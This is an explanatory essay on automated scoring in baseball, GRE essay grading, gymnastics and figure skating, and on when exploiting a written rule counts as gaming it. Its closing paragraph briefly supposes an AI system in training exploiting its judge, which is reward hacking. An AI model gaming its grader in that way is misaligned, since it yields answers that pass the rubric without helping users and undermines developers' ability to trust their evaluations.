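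The rule book defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional box, and MLB first tested one, but curving pitches nicked its edges and made strike calls inconsistent. A flat zone at the front of the plate also failed, because a slow curveball could clip it, land in the dirt and still count as a strike, "even though no one who watches baseball would agree", according to MLB's guide. MLB then put a flat zone over the middle of the plate. It also lowered the zone after players found it taller than they expected, according to Michigan Public (2025). In each case, MLB judged the encoded rule by what people in the sport already considered a strike, even when this meant departing from the written definition.

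The final shape still differs from the zone that umpires called, which was more rounded and reached from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height. For the six-foot batter, the umpires' zone extended up to 1.5 inches higher at the top and 2 inches lower at the bottom. With two balls and two strikes, the umpires' zone covered 449 square inches and the automated one 443. (These figures presumably include pitches that only touch the edge, since the box itself covers about 324 square inches for this batter.) Comparing only the areas would miss that pitchers lost strikes at the top and bottom and gained some in the corners.

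### Why baseball chose challenges

The independent Atlantic League first used full automation in 2019. MLB tried challenges in a minor league in 2022, then tested both systems in Triple-A, the level just below the majors, in 2023 and 2024. With full automation, batters walked more often and games ran longer. Full automation would also have ended pitch framing, the catcher's skill of receiving a ball so that it looks like a strike, and players wanted to keep that skill in the game.

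In a 2023 survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred umpires alone and 16% wanted full automation. Support for full automation was 8% in a later poll reported by Michigan Public. MLB says fans also preferred challenges in minor-league tests, but 69% of the fans it surveyed in spring training in 2025 wanted full automation and 31% wanted human umpires. As MLB reports that question, fans could not choose the challenge system, which may explain the result.

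Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. The batter, pitcher or catcher must challenge within about two seconds, without help. MLB chose two partly because 71% of fans surveyed at Triple-A games wanted no more than four challenges in a game. Games with two per team stayed within four challenges 62% of the time, compared with 30% for games with three. The two-challenge limit therefore reflects how much interruption people will accept rather than how many wrong calls need correcting.

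Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season and won 54% of them, or a little over two corrected calls per game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, so the umpire's decision stood without review on the rest.

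### What players learned to do with a challenge

A player who suspects a wrong call has to weigh the gain from reversing it, *G*, against the value of keeping the challenge for later, *C*. If *p* is the chance that the call was wrong, challenging pays when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

If the call matters as much as a later challenge, the player should be more than 50% sure it is wrong before challenging. If the call matters three times as much, 25% is enough. With the last batter at the plate, a saved challenge is worth almost nothing, so any doubt about the call justifies using it.

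The season's figures fit this reasoning. Players made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth they made 1,366 and won 40%. Walt Weiss, Atlanta's manager, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, compared with 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. Challenges rose from 3.76 per game in March to 4.61 in September. Teams challenged even more often in the playoffs, where batters also won a larger share of their challenges, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

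Because players choose which calls to challenge, the success rate of challenges doesn't measure umpires' accuracy. The system overturned 66% of challenged calls by umpire Andy Fletcher and 42% of those by Jansen Visconti. Fletcher may have made more mistakes, or players may have challenged him only when they were sure.

Under this arrangement, skill at challenging calls also affects results. MLB estimates that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs over the season from challenges and Cleveland lost 13.4. The same wrong call can be overturned or stand depending on whether the team has a challenge left. To stop teams from getting outside help, MLB delays its pitch data and the broadcast strike-zone box by a few seconds and bans teams from using their own tracking systems.

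Challenges are meant to correct the worst mistakes, according to CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?*, but in spring training the system also overturned calls on pitches less than a tenth of an inch from the edge of the strike zone. MLB's guide gives no margin of error for the measurements, so it is unclear whether the machine is more reliable than an umpire on such pitches.

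### Umpires who know that a machine may check them

The Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, thought umpires concentrated harder in 2026 because nobody wants to be embarrassed. A test of checked swings offers some evidence that the possibility of review can change calls. In a checked swing, the batter starts to swing and stops. The rule book doesn't specify how far he can swing before it counts, so MLB's test set a threshold of 45 degrees between the head and handle of the bat.

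KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* (2026) compares two Triple-A leagues. In one, batters could appeal to the machine, and the share of swings that missed the ball fell from 25.3% to 24.1%. In the other, umpires were told to use the same threshold but batters could not appeal, and the share fell only from 23% to 22.9%.

Too few calls were reversed to explain the difference directly. Batters appealed once every four games and won 55.5% of the time, so the machine reversed about one call every seven games. A game has well over a hundred swings, so a drop of 1.2 percentage points removes more than one miss per game. Umpires who expected appeals may have become more reluctant to call a swing. But batters and pitchers in the two leagues may also have changed in other ways, and one season is a short trial.

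In the majors, MLB had expected the automated zone to reduce strikeouts slightly, but the strikeout rate was nearly identical in 2025 and 2026.

### Two scores for one essay

The GRE has used two versions of double scoring. In the older one, which Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) call the check-score model, a person and e-rater each scored every essay. If the scores agreed, the human score stood. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. E-rater's score could trigger another reading but never counted towards the mark.

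In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (2017), Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman argued for combining the human and machine scores. ETS later adopted a rule, which Perelman quoted in 2020, that averages the two scores only if they closely agree and otherwise relies on two people.

Current practice is harder to confirm. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that essays are marked on a six-point scale and receive "a score from the e-rater® scoring engine". Its section on scoring does not mention human raters or a procedure for disagreements. ETS may still average human and machine scores, but universities that use the results cannot tell from the guide.

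Averaging the human and machine scores makes marks more consistent. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average's error has a standard deviation of about 0.42. But averaging also lets gaming of the machine's score affect the mark.

| Effect of the trick | Human | E-rater | Mark with check scoring | Mark with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
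| Moderate | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Extreme | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The example assumes that a second human would also give a 3. A candidate who games e-rater moderately, without fooling the human, can then gain at most half a point through averaging, while extreme gaming, such as nonsense like BABEL's, earns nothing extra. A federation or exam board can reduce this gain by narrowing the permitted difference, but it will then need more second readings.

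A faulty machine also makes more work for human readers. Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased e-rater to simulate training it on less able candidates. With check scoring, this increased the need for extra readings by 5% to 8%. But agreement on the overall writing score also rose, probably because more essays had two human readers.

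The human score can catch failures that the machine's designers didn't foresee. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater gave AI-written GRE essays higher scores than trained human raters did. E-rater was trained on human essays, in which good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. The AI essays had polished language but often weaker arguments. Hao, a research director at ETS, does not consider this a flaw in e-rater, because AI has changed the assumptions behind it. There is still a mismatch, because e-rater gives marks for reasoning that isn't there. The article doesn't give the size of the gap, so it's unclear how many of these essays would have gone to a second reader.

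Double scoring can't catch padding that impresses the human as much as the machine, because their scores agree and nobody looks again.

### When the machine advises

World Gymnastics leaves the decision to its judges, who can consult the camera system's measurements. They can correct the machine when, for example, a coach has blocked a camera. Johanna Gratt, an Austrian judge who worked in Rotterdam, thought the system helped with difficult decisions but still needed refinement and occasional human correction, according to EssentiallySports.

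Letting a judge overrule the machine can also make results worse. Suppose a machine misreads 5% of skills, and the judge catches 60% of these mistakes but overrules 10% of the correct readings. The total error rate is then 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 11.5%, more than twice the machine's rate. To improve on the machine, the judge must overrule fewer than about 3.2% of the correct readings.

Judges may also defer too much to the machine, since they take all the blame if they wrongly overrule it but can point to the screen if they accept a wrong measurement. Responsibility then becomes hard to trace, as in Rotterdam, where athletes blamed the technology for downgrades that the federation attributed to people. Organisers could have judges record a verdict before seeing the measurement, then log any change. The log would show how often judges corrected a mistake after seeing the measurement and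 how often they abandoned a correct verdict.

### Skating's plan to separate technique from artistry

Figure skating plans to use a machine's measurements as advice at first and perhaps give the machine more authority later. Colin Smith, director general of the International Skating Union (ISU), described the plan in a Reuters interview published by the Malaysian newspaper Malay Mail. Six cameras around the rink measure the rotation, height and distance of jumps, as well as positions in spins. These measurements will help the technical panel decide whether a skater completed a jump's rotation and which edge of the blade she took off from. Judges could then concentrate "on the artistry, on the human element".

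In February 2026 the ISU had no timeline for using the cameras in official judging. By May it had decided to use them as a support tool the following season, and was possibly going to integrate them into scoring in stages, according to ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026). It intends to start with singles, then move on to pairs and ice dance, where judging disputes are most common.

Paolo Pizzocari, an Italian federation official and former international judge, argues for this division on the grounds that judges have seconds to assess dozens of criteria, so even honest and experienced ones rely on intuition and make mistakes. Leaving rotations to cameras would let them give more attention to the rest. Jerry Lu, a developer of the skating app OOFSkate, has the same aim, which he describes in Lethbridge Herald (2025) as "taking out the stuff that should be judged without subjectivity".

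Measuring how many degrees a skater turned in the air requires no taste, but a single mark for the quality of a jump can require both measurement and taste. The ISU's guidelines for that mark have included both the jump's height and whether it matches the music. Technical and artistic goals also conflict during a programme. A skater may glide in a straight line for several seconds to prepare for a difficult jump, which helps her complete the rotation but interrupts the choreography.

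Precise measurement can also shift the balance between technique and artistry without any change to the official weights. Suppose technical marks have a standard deviation of 8 points across skaters, while artistic marks have a standard deviation of 2 because judges give nearly everyone a similar score. If the marks are independent, technique accounts for 64/(64 + 4), or 94%, of the variance in the totals. Skaters would learn that medals depend almost entirely on technique. Human judges of artistry therefore have to be willing to give low marks as well as high ones.

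Dividing decisions cleanly between the machine and human judges is most realistic when the machine's question can be answered without considering the rest of the performance. Cameras can determine whether a jump was short of a full rotation, but people still have to decide how many points to deduct for a small shortfall.

### Watanabe's aim of scoring without judges

Morinari Watanabe, the president of World Gymnastics, told The Athletic, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores." He argues that gymnastics must be fair to everyone and that spectators often don't understand how judges reached a score. He hopes to use the current advisory system at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, although the Swiss company Omega holds exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032, according to Kommersant.

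Automation could prevent some of the errors he has in mind. At the 2004 Olympics, judges gave the South Korean gymnast Yang Tae-young the wrong starting value on the parallel bars, which affected the all-around medals. A program that recognised his skills correctly would have given the right value. The 2024 dispute over Jordan Chiles is less clear. A correct first score would have made her inquiry unnecessary, but a better camera can't settle whether the inquiry came too late.

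The system's measurements also need more independent testing. EssentiallySports reports that Fujitsu's system measured the widest angle of split leaps as 1.1 degrees larger, on average, than laboratory motion-capture equipment did. The test involved only nine gymnasts, and an average doesn't show how large the individual errors were. If a rule required 180 degrees, a bias of this size would credit some leaps that fell slightly short.

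Watanabe accepts that people would still have to write the rules and handle exceptional cases. That requires a way to identify the exceptional cases. If the machine flags its own low-confidence verdicts, it will miss errors made with high confidence. If gymnasts can ask for a review, the machine decides first and a person checks it, the reverse of baseball's challenge system. Standaert adds that removing judges would weaken the training of new officials by experienced ones. The federation would eventually run short of people qualified to handle the exceptions.

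### Playing well or gaming the rule

Exceptional cases often involve a performance that satisfies the written rule but seems to defeat its purpose. Philosophers of sport have two main views on what to do in these cases.

Formalists hold that the rules define the game. Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that players agree to rules that forbid the easiest way to reach a goal. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. On this view, someone who breaks the rules isn't really playing, and anyone who wins within them has played well. As the coach Jay Park argued, a taekwondo fighter who scores with a light push kick has done what the game rewards.

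The best argument for formalism is fairness. Fighters train for years under a published rule, and an official who cancels a point because the kick was ugly has changed that rule after the event. The objection is that formalism can't explain why anyone should ever change a rule. When MLB moved its zone so that curveballs in the dirt no longer counted as strikes, it relied on an idea of a good pitch that wasn't in the zone's definition.

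The opposing view is that officials should read the rules in light of the abilities the sport exists to test. J. S. Russell defends it in *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?* (1999) with an 1880s baseball case. A runner named Reddy Mack scored, then got in the catcher's way so that a team-mate could score too. The rules forbade a base runner to interfere with a fielder, but Mack, having scored, was no longer a base runner. The umpire refused to count the second run. Hardly anyone would want the letter of the rule to prevail here, because baseball would then become partly a wrestling match.

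The difficulty is that people disagree about a sport's purpose. Pitch framing wins strikes for pitches that missed the zone, so a strict reading of the strike zone's purpose would treat it as gaming the umpire, but many players regard it as one of a catcher's finest skills. Framing may differ from the push kick because it is difficult and adds to what a catcher must master, whereas light kicks replaced much of what fighters used to practise. But Park would say that push kicks require skill too.

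In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what is allowed. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set it before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. An encoded scoring rule is an extreme case of a rule, while a judge marking artistry applies a standard.

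A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply. If writing a rule takes extra work *D* and saves *s* on each decision, it is worthwhile when the number of decisions exceeds *D*/*s*. Judging by early figures for challenges, umpires make roughly 380,000 ball and strike calls in a major-league season, so spending years defining the zone can be worthwhile. An incident like Mack's is so rare that it takes less work to let an umpire decide when it happens.

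Kaplow argues for rules on the ground that people can learn them in advance and act accordingly. One objection is that people also learn how close they can go to a sharp line, and that the line misses cases nobody foresaw. Kaplow would reply that critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard, although a rule can be as detailed as its writers like. A sensor that distinguishes the sole of the foot from the instep still applies a rule, but its designers have to know about the push kick before they can write that rule.

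A federation can combine machine scoring with human judgment if it tells competitors beforehand. World Taekwondo's rules let a referee cancel points that follow a prohibited act, and a rule could likewise let officials refuse credit for a technique that imitates a skill without performing it. Where the rules give officials no such power, it is usually fairest to let the result stand and change the rule before the next event, because the competitor played well under a bad rule that the organisers are responsible for fixing.

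This argument for letting results stand depends on what organisers owe to people who trained under a published rule. It has little force when an AI system in training exploits its judge, because the developer can start again with a better rule without taking a result away from any competitor. People who later use the system also need good answers, and a bad answer doesn't help them even if it complied with the rubric.
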